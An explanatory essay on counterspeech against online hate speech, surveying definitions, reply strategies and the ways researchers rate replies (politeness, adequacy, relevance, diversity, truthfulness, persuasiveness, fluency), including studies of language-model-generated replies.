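# What makes good counterspeech, and how its qualities are measured

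## Counterspeech and the ways of judging it

Counterspeech is a reply that opposes a hateful or toxic message without removing it. Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, nationality or sex. Toxic messages are a broader category that covers any rude, abusive or hateful message likely to drive people out of a discussion. American lawyers usually trace the idea of answering such speech instead of banning it to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1927 Supreme Court opinion that the remedy was "more speech, not enforced silence".

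The Dangerous Speech Project, a nonprofit that studies speech likely to lead to violence between groups, defines counterspeech as "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to ...". The Future of Free Speech's *A Toolkit on Using Counterspeech to Tackle Online Hate Speech* lists this definition and four others. The five differ on whether the reply has to be civil (most do not require it) and whether it has to answer a particular post. If it has to answer a particular post, a feminist essay about misogyny in general is a counter-narrative, not counterspeech. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 43 studies, found that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with text, mostly treat the two terms as synonyms.

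Ordinary users write a good deal of counterspeech. *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all American. Of these, 70% had responded to hate speech at some point, including by private message or downvote, but only 8% did so often. In the standard success story, David Abitbol, a web developer in Jerusalem, answered the antisemitic tweets of Megan Phelps-Roper, a member of the Westboro Baptist Church, with jokes, questions and some warmth. She eventually left the church and now argues against her old views.

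Other counterspeakers work in groups. The largest is #iamhere, which the journalist Mina Dennert started in Sweden in 2016 and which has over 150,000 members. Its administrators pick a few hateful comments under news articles on Facebook, and members post factual replies and like one another's, so that Facebook ranks the replies above the abuse. Staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also write counterspeech, and CONAN, a dataset from 2019, pairs hateful messages with replies by NGO workers. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies. Close to half reused an existing dataset, and two thirds of those used CONAN or a dataset derived from it.

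Language models are the newest source of counterspeech. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, to generate replies for political communities on Reddit. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of how counterspeech bots influence bystanders, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write replies in Chinese.

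### Why not remove the message, and why automate the reply

Platforms have more forceful tools, such as deleting posts, banning accounts, ranking content lower in the feed, or making it harder to post. Each has known faults. Bans can move offenders to less regulated sites (Ping, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Behind the Counter*), and automatic filters miss subtle hate and misjudge some communities. The Appeals Centre Europe, which hears users' complaints that a platform deleted too much or too little, held that platforms had decided wrongly in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). Reporting a post may not help much either. Platforms took down about 19% of flagged antisemitic content and about 18% of content that nobody had flagged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users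 flagging*.

Platforms can also choose to remove less. After Meta eased its moderation rules in 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, compared nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress from the six months before the change and the six months after. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). American politics also changed a great deal in those months, so the comparison can't show that Meta's new rules caused the whole rise, but more abuse stayed up for people to answer.

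Volume is therefore one reason to have a machine write counterspeech, and the others are the strain and danger for people who write it. Mun and colleagues also interviewed ten experienced activists, most of them unpaid. One spent up to two hours looking for a conversation worth joining, and another said of writing a reply that it "takes me forever". Some became targets themselves. In the survey, 31% of those who had seen hate speech gave fear of anger or threats as a reason for staying silent, 22% cited not knowing what to say, and 21% cited lack of time. Ping and colleagues surveyed 458 Americans and found that women, younger people, the better educated and those who regularly witness online hate worried more than others about exposure and retaliation.

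But in the survey by Mun and colleagues, the most common reason for staying silent was that people did not think a reply would have any impact (73%). A model that drafts replies in a second helps with time, wording and perhaps fear, but not with that doubt. Settling that question requires finding out which replies are good, and for whom.

### Three audiences and a running example

A reply to a hateful message has three possible audiences. The first is the message's author, whom the counterspeaker hopes to persuade, or at least to stop. The second is the bystanders who read the thread. The third is the targeted group, for whom a reply can be a sign that they are not alone. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation*, note that counterspeakers more often write for bystanders than for the author. Activists speak of the "movable middle",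 readers without firm opinions whom an argument might still reach.

A reply that helps one audience can fail with another. Chung and colleagues describe one experiment in which correcting false claims left participants more willing to justify violence, and another in which factual correction supported the victims and kept them from responding with hate.

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. Message M reads "immigrants never work and only take benefits". Three replies appear below it:

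- Reply A: "most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes"
- Reply B: "true, immigrants never work and take benefits"
- Reply C: "please be kind to everyone"

A rebuts M. B agrees with M, so it is not counterspeech under any of the definitions, even though it stays on topic. C is harder to classify because it is polite and vaguely opposes hostility, but anyone could post it unchanged under a quarrel about football or parking. A bystander who half believes M learns nothing about immigrants from it.

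A uses only one of several strategies. Most lists of them go back to a 2016 study of Twitter by Susan Benesch, founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, and her colleagues, which later researchers extended. The common ones, each with an invented answer to M, are:

- facts: reply A
- pointing out hypocrisy: "last week you said they were taking all the jobs"
- warning of consequences: "your employer can read this"
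- denouncing: "that is a slur on millions of people, drop it"
- empathy: "money is tight for me too, but my neighbours from abroad didn't cause it"
- humour: "my surgeon will be surprised to hear it"
- questions: "which immigrants do you mean, and where are the figures from?"

Some lists of counterspeech strategies also include hostile replies. Bonaldi and colleagues advise against them because hostility can backfire and discourage other counterspeakers from joining in. They also say a warning should never become a threat. They report that language models given no specific instructions tend to use a few general strategies, such as denouncing.

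### Judging the text and measuring the effect

There are two ways to find out whether A is better than C. One is to judge the text. A person or a program reads the reply, usually next to M, and scores it for a property that a good reply ought to have. Cima and colleagues name six: politeness, adequacy, relevance, diversity, truthfulness and persuasiveness. Nobody has to post anything, and a researcher can score thousands of replies.

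The other way to judge a reply is to post it and measure its effects. Chung and colleagues sort these measurements into three kinds. Social impact covers likes, shares, views and clicks. Behavioural change is a difference in what people do, such as whether an account keeps using racial slurs. Attitude change is a difference in what people think, which researchers measure through surveys and interviews.

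Measuring the effect of a reply requires a comparison. If the person who posted M reads A and posts nothing more about immigrants for a month, A may have worked, or the person may have lost interest, gone on holiday, or moved to another site. An experimenter therefore needs to take a set of people who post hateful messages, reply to a random half of them, leave the other half alone, and count the hateful posts from each half afterwards. The difference between the halves is the behavioural effect. Abitbol's exchange with Phelps-Roper has no such comparison, so we cannot tell from it how often the same approach would succeed.

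NLP researchers call the two approaches intrinsic evaluation, which judges the text on its own, and extrinsic evaluation, which judges its impact on a task or goal. Bonaldi and colleagues surveyed 43 studies and found only one extrinsic evaluation, a questionnaire in which NGO workers rated a tool that suggested replies to them. Researchers have since run field trials of generated replies, with mixed results.

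Persuasiveness can mean either a rater's judgment or a measured effect, and the two are easily confused. If a rater reads A and gives it 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness, the score is the rater's guess about how A would affect someone else, either the author of M or a wavering bystander. This is usually called perceived persuasiveness. The guess may be good, but only an experiment can check it.

### Rating scales, agreement and rank correlation

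Most human judgements of counterspeech are scores on a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that usually runs from 1 to 5. A rater might see M and a reply and be asked "How relevant is this reply to the message?", with 1 for "not at all" and 5 for "completely". Reply A might get a 5 and reply C a 2. Reply B could reasonably get a 4 or a 5 for relevance, since it is entirely about M, but a 1 for being a suitable way to challenge M, which is why researchers ask about several properties separately. The scores are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily as big as the step from 4 to 5.

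One rater's scores may reflect only that rater's taste, so studies use several raters and compute their agreement, meaning how far they give the same scores beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two raters mark ten replies as either "opposes the message" or "does not", and they give the same mark to eight of them, or 80%. If each rater marked five replies as opposing and five as not, random marking in those proportions would still produce matches about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

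Now suppose each rater marks nine of the ten replies as opposing and one as not, but they disagree about which one is not. They again match on eight. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than guessing even though raw agreement is still 80%. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Low agreement need not mean the raters were careless. Bonaldi and colleagues regard the choice of the best reply as subjective, so they recommend raters of varied backgrounds.

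Sometimes it is better to compare how judges order replies than the exact scores they give. Suppose a lenient judge gives replies A, C and B the scores 5, 4 and 3, and a strict judge gives them 3, 2 and 1. The scores differ, but the order is the same. Rank correlation measures how far two judges agree on the order. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed), and here it is 1. A third judge who values gentleness might put C first, then A, then B. Spearman's rho, which is based on the differences in position, is then 0.5 between this judge and either of the others. Kendall's tau compares the replies in pairs. Two pairs are in the same order and one is swapped, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A real study would need many more than three replies, and even a correlation of 1 would not prove either judge right, since both could make the same mistake.

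Rank correlation is especially useful for comparing human ratings with indicators, which are numbers that a program computes from the text and that researchers take as signs of some property. Many indicators run from 0 to 1 and human ratings from 1 to 5, so the scores themselves cannot match. The two can still rank the replies in the same order, but often they do not. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, 2024), an earlier study of replies from LLaMA2-13B, found a poor correlation between the indicators and the human ratings, and took this as a sign that they assess different aspects of a reply.

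## The six properties and the reasons for them

Cima and colleagues treat their six properties, from politeness to persuasiveness, as goals for counterspeech in general. They justify each in a sentence or two, usually with a citation, but did not derive the list from data. Raters in other studies score replies for different qualities, such as coherence, informativeness, cogency or aggressiveness, according to *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026). The six properties are a sensible choice, but the reasons for them vary a lot in strength, and one citation has little to do with the property it is meant to support.

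### Earlier advice for people who write replies

Advice for human counterspeakers is older than the list. Benesch, Ruths and colleagues (2016) wrote *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech* after studying exchanges on Twitter. They count counterspeech as successful if it has a good effect on the writer of the hateful message, who may apologise, recant or delete it, or on the audience. Signs of a good effect on the audience are long conversations that stay civil and other people joining the counterspeech. They concentrated on the writers of hateful messages because these writers are easier to study, though they suspected that effects on the audience matter more.

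Besides warnings, empathy and humour, Benesch and colleagues recommend using images and labelling a message as hateful or racist. They discourage insults and harassment. They also discourage fact-checking, because people committed to a view tend to fit new facts into it. In one of their success stories, students at the University of Illinois attacked their chancellor in racist and misogynist tweets after she refused them a snow day. Alumni pointed out that employers could read the tweets, and many students deleted them. Stories like this show that a strategy can work but not how often it fails, and the researchers say they do not know whether such changes last.

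Activists give similar advice. *A tool for countering online hate and harassment*, a short list of dos and don'ts that NetFamilyNews adapted from Benesch's guide, tells counterspeakers to correct false information civilly, with a link to a source, and not to talk down to people or pick at their spelling. Members of #iamhere also avoid confronting hateful commenters, according to the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat.

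Most of the six properties already appear in this advice. Diversity is missing, probably because a volunteer who writes three replies in an evening has little need for a rule against repetition, unlike a program that writes thousands.

### Politeness

Cima and colleagues offer two reasons for politeness. One is ethical: counterspeech should not add to the hostility, a reason that needs no experiment. The other is practical: polite messages are more likely to draw authors and bystanders into a constructive exchange. For this they cite Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, who collected 34,115 replies to hateful comments from 39 Reddit communities and scored the conversation that came after each reply. The score is

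S = 0.8 × U − 0.2 × C

U is the sum of the square roots of each participant's number of uncivil comments, and C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, four uncivil comments from four people (U = 4) count as worse than four from one person (U = 2). The score was tested on 194 pairs of conversations for which two annotators had agreed which was more uncivil, and it matched their judgment on 183.

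Yu and colleagues compared replies followed by the most uncivil quarter of conversations with replies followed by the least uncivil quarter. Replies in the uncivil group contained more angry, disgusted and hateful words, and fewer positive ones. This supports "don't be angry" better than "be polite", because the study counted words from a lexicon and did not measure courtesy. The finding is also only a correlation, and they make no causal claim. A viler comment may attract both angrier replies and a more uncivil conversation. On average, only 2.36 comments follow a reply, so a single comment can decide which group the reply falls in. A lone civil comment gives a score of −0.2, just enough for the civil group, while a lone uncivil one gives 0.8, which puts the reply in the uncivil group.

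There are clear exceptions too. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict the level of incivility and examined 200 of its mistakes. In 16% of them, an uncivil conversation followed a civil reply. One of these replies objected that calling people a cancer went too far and asked the author to follow a community rule. In another 18%, a calm conversation followed a rude reply.

In the running example, reply C ("please be kind to everyone") is the politest of the three replies to message M and does the least against it. Many people would say that M deserves an angrier answer, and that demanding politeness protects the wrong person's comfort. Such a demand is usually called tone policing. In *Tone-Policing and the Assertion of Authority* (2022), the philosopher Alice MacLachlan writes that the tone policer first shifts the conversation from what someone said to how they said it, then refuses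 to go on until the tone changes, with no justification beyond the policer's own discomfort. *Anger, Moral Address, and Claimant Injustice* argues that anger communicates something, that silencing it systematically is an injustice, and that calls for civility often contribute to that injustice. On this view, a rating scheme that takes points off an immigrant's furious answer to M wrongs that person.

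MacLachlan's own account partly defends politeness, because she does not count every remark about tone as tone policing. When she trained for crisis intervention work, trainees learned to adjust their tone because of its effect on the people they were helping, and she sees nothing wrong with that. Advice to avoid insults because they entrench the author of a hateful post in their views is similar. It also matters who is speaking. Participants in *Echoes of Norms* valued harsh replies from people, as a form of justice and a way to impose consequences for hate, but expected the bot to stay civil. One said "my own harsher counterspeech helps me vent" but wanted AI in a supporting role. A bot's courtesy does not silence anyone's anger, so the defence works well for generated replies, but less well when the same scale is used to grade replies by the people under attack.

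Courtesy can weaken condemnation, even from a bot. The same participants found warm, positive replies too mild to condemn the hate but not warm enough to count as empathy, though *Echoes of Norms* presents this as an exploratory result. As a compromise, Benesch's guide recommends condemning the message without insults. "That is a slur on millions of people, drop it" is firm without being abusive. NetFamilyNews goes further, telling readers never to call a person a bigot. But one of the guide's own successes involved such a label. In 2013 a man tweeted his outrage that an "Arab" had become Miss America (she was not Arab). Other users called him a racist, and two days later he apologised and mentioned the label.

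### Adequacy and relevance

Relevance and adequacy are easy to confuse. A relevant reply fits the specific content and context of the thread. An adequate reply is suitable as an intervention because it addresses or challenges the harm in the message. Reply B ("true, immigrants never work and take benefits") is relevant but inadequate. Cima and colleagues report a real example, in which one of their models answered a toxic comment with "I'm sorry but I don't see how your statement is hateful." That reply is polite and on topic, but it excuses the comment. A generous rater might call Reply C adequate, but it is not relevant, because it is not about M.

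A reply can also disagree with a hateful message without being adequate. For this property, Cima and colleagues cite a survey by Bonaldi and colleagues, which discusses a reply to a call to kill all Jews. The reply says there are alternatives to "removing" Jews, such as converting them to another religion. This is a logically valid argument against killing, but it is terrible counterspeech because it accepts that Jews are a problem in need of a solution. Replying to M with "some of them work, so only deport the others" would make the same mistake.

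Adequacy is arguably too vague to be a property. Raters asked whether a reply is "suitable as counterspeech" may just report whether they like it. The definition has also changed. In the earlier paper by Cima, an adequate reply had to show, as a moderator would, that somebody had noticed the violation and managed it, so as to discourage the next one. Reply A ("most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes") doesn't do this, but it is adequate under the newer wording. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) had raters score "suitability", meaning whether a reply's style fits the conversation and its rules of civility. Those scores are therefore not comparable with Cima's adequacy scores.

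A list of properties still needs one that excludes the reply about converting Jews, which is relevant and contains no insults. A vague question about adequacy does this, but raters would probably agree more often if they also had a few examples of replies that oppose a message while accepting its premise.

Relevance matters because generic replies resonate less. One of the sources cited for this is Cresci, Trujillo and Fagni (2022). *Personalized Interventions for Online Moderation* criticises platforms for applying each intervention in the same way to every user and proposes tailoring it. The paper concerns moderation in general and does not compare specific replies with generic ones, so it supports relevance only by analogy.

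Philosophers, by contrast, worry that a specific answer keeps the hateful claim in view. *Counterspeech* (Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson, 2023), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes several ways this could do harm. Repeating a claim makes it more familiar, and people find familiar claims easier to believe. An answer can also imply that the claim was credible enough to need one. And because attention is scarce, a long answer leaves less of it for anything else. The survey adds that recent experiments suggest people exaggerate the risk of backfire, but those experiments tested fact-checks of misinformation, not replies to hate speech. In a 2023 article on both misinformation and hate speech, the philosopher Rachel Fraser sets out alternatives to this focus on salience and shows that they lead to different advice on how to build counterspeech.

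This worry is not a reason to drop relevance, because a reply can be about a message without repeating it. Cepollaro and colleagues distinguish a negative style, which rebuts the falsehood, from a positive style, which puts forward something true. "It is false that immigrants never work" is negative, and A is positive. A shares only the word "and" with M, while six of B's seven words come from M. This difference will affect any indicator that counts shared words.

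Engaging closely with a comment may also lead to more incivility. In the Reddit data of Yu and colleagues, replies that quoted the hateful comment, contained negations or question marks, or addressed its author as "you" tended to precede more uncivil conversations. These are ordinary ways of responding to what a particular person said. But this too is a correlation, and people may quote and negate more when the comment is worse.

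### Diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of replies. If a system posts the same reply under three hundred messages, each copy is as polite and true as the first, but the set still fails. Cima and colleagues argue that varied replies can appeal to a broader range of users and situations, and that predictable replies seem less genuine. The second reason is easy to believe, since a customer service apology seems less sincere when it is repeated word for word. The first may well be right, but the paper they cite for it is about Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and doesn't support a claim about varied replies.

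Diversity is only worth having among replies that are each acceptable on their own. A, B and C have almost no words in common, so they form a very diverse set, but B agrees with M and C could be posted under any argument. A system could even raise its diversity by sometimes going off topic.

A diversity score also depends on which answers are compared. Ten different answers to M show that a system has more than one way to answer it. One answer to each of ten different messages, which is closer to what Cima and colleagues measure, will vary partly because the messages vary. A system that answers each message specifically will therefore produce some diversity, so the score partly measures relevance.

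Diversity also conflicts with consistency. Cima and colleagues prompt their model to act as a moderator of a subreddit, one of Reddit's communities, and people expect moderators to treat like cases alike. Suppose two users post M on the same day. One gets a joke about a foreign surgeon, and the other gets a warning that an employer might be reading. The second user has a fair complaint. Moderators can avoid this by varying the wording while keeping the judgement and its severity constant, but they then lose some strategies, because humour, empathy and warning differ in severity as well as in wording. Ordinary users and NGO volunteers have no duty of consistency and can use all of them. Moderators may not lose much, since the replies that raters liked best in Cima and colleagues' experiment were among the more formulaic ones.

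### Truthfulness

Cima and colleagues want replies to be accurate and factual because accuracy preserves credibility and trust in the community. The earlier paper by Cima adds a stricter demand, that a reply should not mislead. Reply A could be correct for a country as a whole and still mislead in a thread about refugees who arrived last month and may not yet have permission to work.

Counterspeech should be truthful, and Bonaldi and colleagues warn in their survey that language models produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model's draft answer to a hateful claim about transgender people mentioned "the rise in hate crimes, incidents of which are down to 28 percent". A human reviewer corrected this to say that incidents had almost doubled. The uncorrected draft would have given whoever made the claim an easy target, and bystanders a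 reason to side with them.

Cima and colleagues define truthfulness as accuracy, but they asked raters to judge whether a reply was truthful in the sense of "honest, sincere". A person who sincerely repeats a wrong figure is honest but inaccurate. Raters who read a reply for a few seconds, without looking anything up, can form an impression of its sincerity but can hardly check its facts. Their scores probably reflect a reply's tone more than its accuracy.

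Another difficulty is that much good counterspeech, such as jokes, questions and denunciations, contains no facts to check. Bonaldi and colleagues say that counterspeech need not contain evidence, and Benesch and colleagues think that facts seldom persuade a committed author, though they may help an uninformed audience. Some scoring rules give such replies low marks. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of multilingual counterspeech, gives a reply with only one fact at most 3 out of 5 for factuality, and gives a 4 or 5 only for two or more very specific facts. A makes one general statement, so it would score badly, and the surgeon joke would score worse, although neither need be false.

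It would be better to score a reply's accuracy separately from how much information it gives. No reply should say anything false, and jokes usually meet that standard easily. The amount of information matters only when the reply is meant to inform.

### Persuasiveness

Cima and colleagues define persuasive counterspeech as counterspeech that encourages a change of attitude or behaviour, either in the person who wrote the hate speech or among bystanders, to whom it can promote better norms. They cite Hong and colleagues, who tried to generate replies that lead to low incivility in the conversation that follows, scored as Yu and colleagues score it. Hong and colleagues also considered what the person who wrote the hate speech does next. In training, they gave their model a reward of 2 if that person was likely to return without hate, 1 if likely to stay away, and 0 if likely to return with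 more hate.

They used classifiers trained on real Reddit threads to predict these outcomes for their own replies. They did not observe the outcomes directly because they considered it difficult and "arguably unethical" to post generated text into real conversations. Such classifiers are useful but far from perfect. When they pick which of two replies leads to the more civil conversation, their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, is 0.66 to 0.75.

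None of these outcomes is a change of mind. If M's author replies "fair enough, but I still think they cost us money", that earns the full reward. If the author reads A, changes their mind and never posts again, that earns half. Benesch and colleagues would count it as a success if the author merely deleted M. Cima and colleagues' raters judged whether a reply would persuade the author to re-engage civilly and whether it would steer the conversation back to civil discourse. Civility is a reasonable goal and probably easier to reach than a change of mind, but a high score for "persuasiveness" does not mean that raters expected anyone to change their views on immigrants.

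Those two ratings also leave out the people M attacks. Cepollaro and colleagues describe an influential account on which the main harm of hate speech is that it undermines its targets' assurance of their standing in society. On that account, counterspeech works when it reassures the targets. They also distinguish false beliefs from bad feelings. Figures may correct the belief that all Muslims support terrorism without removing the stigma, and a joke at the bigot's expense or a word of solidarity might do more to reduce it. A warning such as "your employer can read this" may get M deleted within the hour, but it gives bystanders no information and immigrants little comfort. "That is a slur on millions of people, drop it" may enrage the author but reassure an immigrant reading the thread.

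Strictly speaking, persuasiveness is therefore a relation between a text and a reader rather than a property of the text, which is a good reason to name the audience when asking for a rating. Persuasiveness is still worth keeping as a criterion, since most counterspeakers write to have some effect.

Making a message more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Extra training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. Both methods worked by getting the models to give more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also systematically made it less accurate.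 The experiments tested political conversations, not replies to hateful posts, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the writer of a fact-based reply to M may also be tempted to pile up factual claims to be persuasive.

Cepollaro and colleagues give a thought experiment that makes the choice harder. Ten people believe a falsehood about dieting. One reply attacks the credibility of the person who spread it, and nine of the ten drop the belief without understanding why it is false. Another reply presents the data, and only five drop the belief, but they know why it is false. Which reply is better depends partly on how people then behave and partly on how much one values understanding. Neither reply is false, though. A persuasive but false reply is easier to judge, because it risks the community's trust in later corrections. This is a reason to require every reply to be truthful,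 rather than let a high persuasiveness score make up for a low truthfulness score.

### Adaptation, personalisation and artificiality

Cima and colleagues add three properties for contextualised counterspeech, which a model writes using information about the conversation, the community or the author. Two of them are adaptation and personalisation. An adapted reply reflects the norms, tone and content of the community or conversation, while a personalised reply reflects the traits or history of the individual author. In a forum for economists, an adapted answer to M might cite employment rates. If M's author had recently posted about losing a warehouse job, a personalised answer might begin by mentioning the job loss. Such replies are meant to meet less resistance. But personalisation raises the worry that a stranger or a machine has been reading the author's old posts, and Cima and colleagues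 raise concerns about profiling and manipulation.

Artificiality is the degree to which a reply seems machine-made. Lower is better, because people may dismiss an automated reply or feel that it deceived them. Making a reply more polite may also make it seem more artificial. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) used a politeness classifier and found that AI-generated replies were more polite on average than human ones (2.37 against 2.14).

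### Which properties get an indicator and which a question

Cima and colleagues measure only one of the six properties, relevance, with both an indicator and a question for human raters, so they can compare the two directly only there. They measure politeness and diversity with indicators alone, and adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness with questions alone.

Cima and colleagues measure politeness indirectly, by computing toxicity with Perspective and treating a low score as a good sign. They acknowledge that a highly toxic reply cannot be respectful, but a reply with low toxicity may still be rude. For example, "How brave of you to type that" contains no insult but is not polite. Since nobody rated politeness directly, their study also cannot show whether people find firm condemnation impolite.

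The table uses ROUGE, a score of how many words or word sequences two texts share.

| Property | What a judge has to decide | Judged on | Indicator in Cima and colleagues | Statement that raters scored from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Is the reply respectful? | one reply | Perspective toxicity score, lower is better (a stand-in) | none |
| Adequacy | Does the reply suitably challenge the harm in the message? | one reply, with the message | none | The response is suitable as counterspeech |
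| Relevance | Is the reply about this message and this thread? | one reply, with the message | ROUGE between message and reply | The response is relevant to the toxic post |
| Diversity | Do the replies differ from one another? | a set of replies | 1 minus the average ROUGE between replies | none |
| Truthfulness | Is the reply accurate and not misleading? | one reply, with the facts | none | The response is truthful (honest, sincere) |
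| Persuasiveness | Would the reply change what a given audience thinks or does? | one reply, with a named audience | none | Two statements: it would bring the author back in a civil manner; it would steer the conversation back to civility |

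## Why fluency and grammaticality are often left out

None of the six properties covers whether a reply is in correct, natural English. Cima and colleagues left this out because they think modern language models already write well enough. Earlier studies of generated counterspeech often checked for it, and some researchers still do.

### How researchers score the language

A grammatical sentence follows the rules of its language, and a fluent one also reads naturally. Most scoring instructions merge the two. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), a paper on turning structured data into sentences, crowd workers rated fluency on a 7-point scale, where a fluent text was "grammatical, natural, and could have been produced by a skilled native speaker". *How Controllable Are Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, with a rubric from 0 to 4. Its example of a 1 is "He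 go store yesterday buy milk not have", and a 4 is for text that nobody could tell from good human writing.

The labels are not always consistent. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024) uses "adequacy" to mean grammar, coherence and fluency. Reply B could score very well on adequacy in this sense, even though it agrees with the hateful message M.

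Raters also find it hard to judge a text's language separately from its meaning. One text in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* contained the phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but makes no sense, since Shehbaz Sharif is a Pakistani politician. The paper suggests that raters may mistake such nonsense for a lack of fluency.

Perplexity is an automatic alternative. A language model reads a text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words,

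perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of the N probabilities)

If the model gives each of the seven words in reply A ("most newcomers hold jobs and pay taxes") a probability of 1 in 20, A's perplexity is 20. A lower number means the text was more predictable to the model. *Keep it Simple* (2021), a paper on rewriting text in simpler words, uses the average log-probability directly. A rewrite scores 1 if its average is at least as high as the original's, 0.5 if it is lower by 0.65, and 0 if it is lower by 1.3 or more.

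Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, so clichés tend to score well. Reply C ("please be kind to everyone") would probably score better than A, and the joke about the foreign surgeon might score worse than both.

Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, tried to fix this by asking separately whether a sentence is acceptable. Their score, GRUEN, needs no reference reply and adds up four parts:

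- Grammaticality. BERT, a language model from Google, estimates how likely each word is given all the others in the sentence. Another copy of BERT, trained on 10,657 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, judges whether the sentence is acceptable.
- Non-redundancy. The text loses 0.1 each time two of its sentences overlap too much on one of four measures.
- Focus. The text loses 0.1 each time two neighbouring sentences have too little to do with each other.
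- Structure and coherence. A model trained to notice swapped passages checks whether the sentences are in a sensible order.

GRUEN's total score runs from 0 to 1. On 2,086 machine-written news summaries, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for overall linguistic quality, against 0.17 for the best version of ROUGE, and 0.43 for grammar alone. It is therefore useful but can't replace a human reader. Reply A is a single sentence, so it has no sentence pairs to compare and only the grammar part matters.

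### When the language was a real problem

The counterspeech system in Zhu and Bhat's *Generate, Prune, Select* (2021) has three steps. One model writes many candidate replies, a BERT model removes the ungrammatical ones, and a last step picks the most relevant of the rest. The grammar step would be unnecessary if the candidates were reliably grammatical. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (2020), GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote the drafts, and NGO staff corrected them after a filtering step.

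By 2022 the repair work was partly automatic. In *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022) compared several models and several ways of choosing the next word, and proposed another model to edit the drafts. Models that write from left to right and choose with some randomness did best. But grammar was no longer the main complaint. Bonaldi (2025) identifies vagueness as a major weakness in *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis that includes a similar comparison. The models tended to write replies that would fit any input, as C does despite its perfect grammar.

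### The ceiling argument

If every system scores about 4.9 out of 5 for grammar, the small differences between them are mostly noise and can't show which system is better. Raters' time is limited, so it makes sense to spend it on questions with more varied answers.

Cima and colleagues support the claim about modern models with a 2024 journal survey of text generation. This is an odd source because *Pretrained Language Models for Text Generation* (2022), apparently an earlier version of the same survey, was online in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and covers text generation in general, not counterspeech.

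*Deconstructing Stereotypes* has better evidence. Three native speakers per language rated replies by Ministral, an open model, to 25 hateful messages in English, Spanish and Italian. The model answered each message under four prompts, which gave it different amounts of information about the stereotype behind the message. "Correctness" covers grammar, syntax and fluency, and "factuality" is the number of specific facts in a reply.

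| Language | Correctness, lowest to highest of the four prompts | Factuality, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.96 to 4.99 | 2.37 to 4.39 |
| Spanish | 4.67 to 4.88 | 2.69 to 3.72 |
| Italian | 4.79 to 4.87 | 2.35 to 4.29 |

The raters also voted for the reply they liked best. In English and Italian together, the prompt with the highest correctness score got 8 of 150 votes and the prompt with the lowest got 100, so correctness did not help in choosing between these prompts.

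Research on generated counterspeech has moved accordingly, and *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2026) describes recent work as concentrating on controlling a reply's attributes, such as its strategy or intent.

A system can average near 5 and still produce broken replies. One garbled reply in a hundred would hardly change the average, but a system that posts thousands of replies would publish dozens of garbled ones. Grammar is probably more useful as a pass-or-fail check on each reply than as a score for comparing systems.

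### Where the argument is weaker

Scores are a little lower outside English. The Spanish scores in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* vary by 0.21 between prompts, compared with 0.03 for English, and the two prompts that gave the model details of the stereotype produced the better Spanish. The human raters also saw only replies from the model that had done best in the automatic tests. The paper calls Spanish and Italian low-resource languages, but a great deal of text exists in both. Basque, which has much less training text, would be a harder test, and a near-perfect score in English may not carry over to it. A shared task on multilingual counterspeech, in which several teams build systems for the same data, included Basque alongside English, Spanish and Italian.

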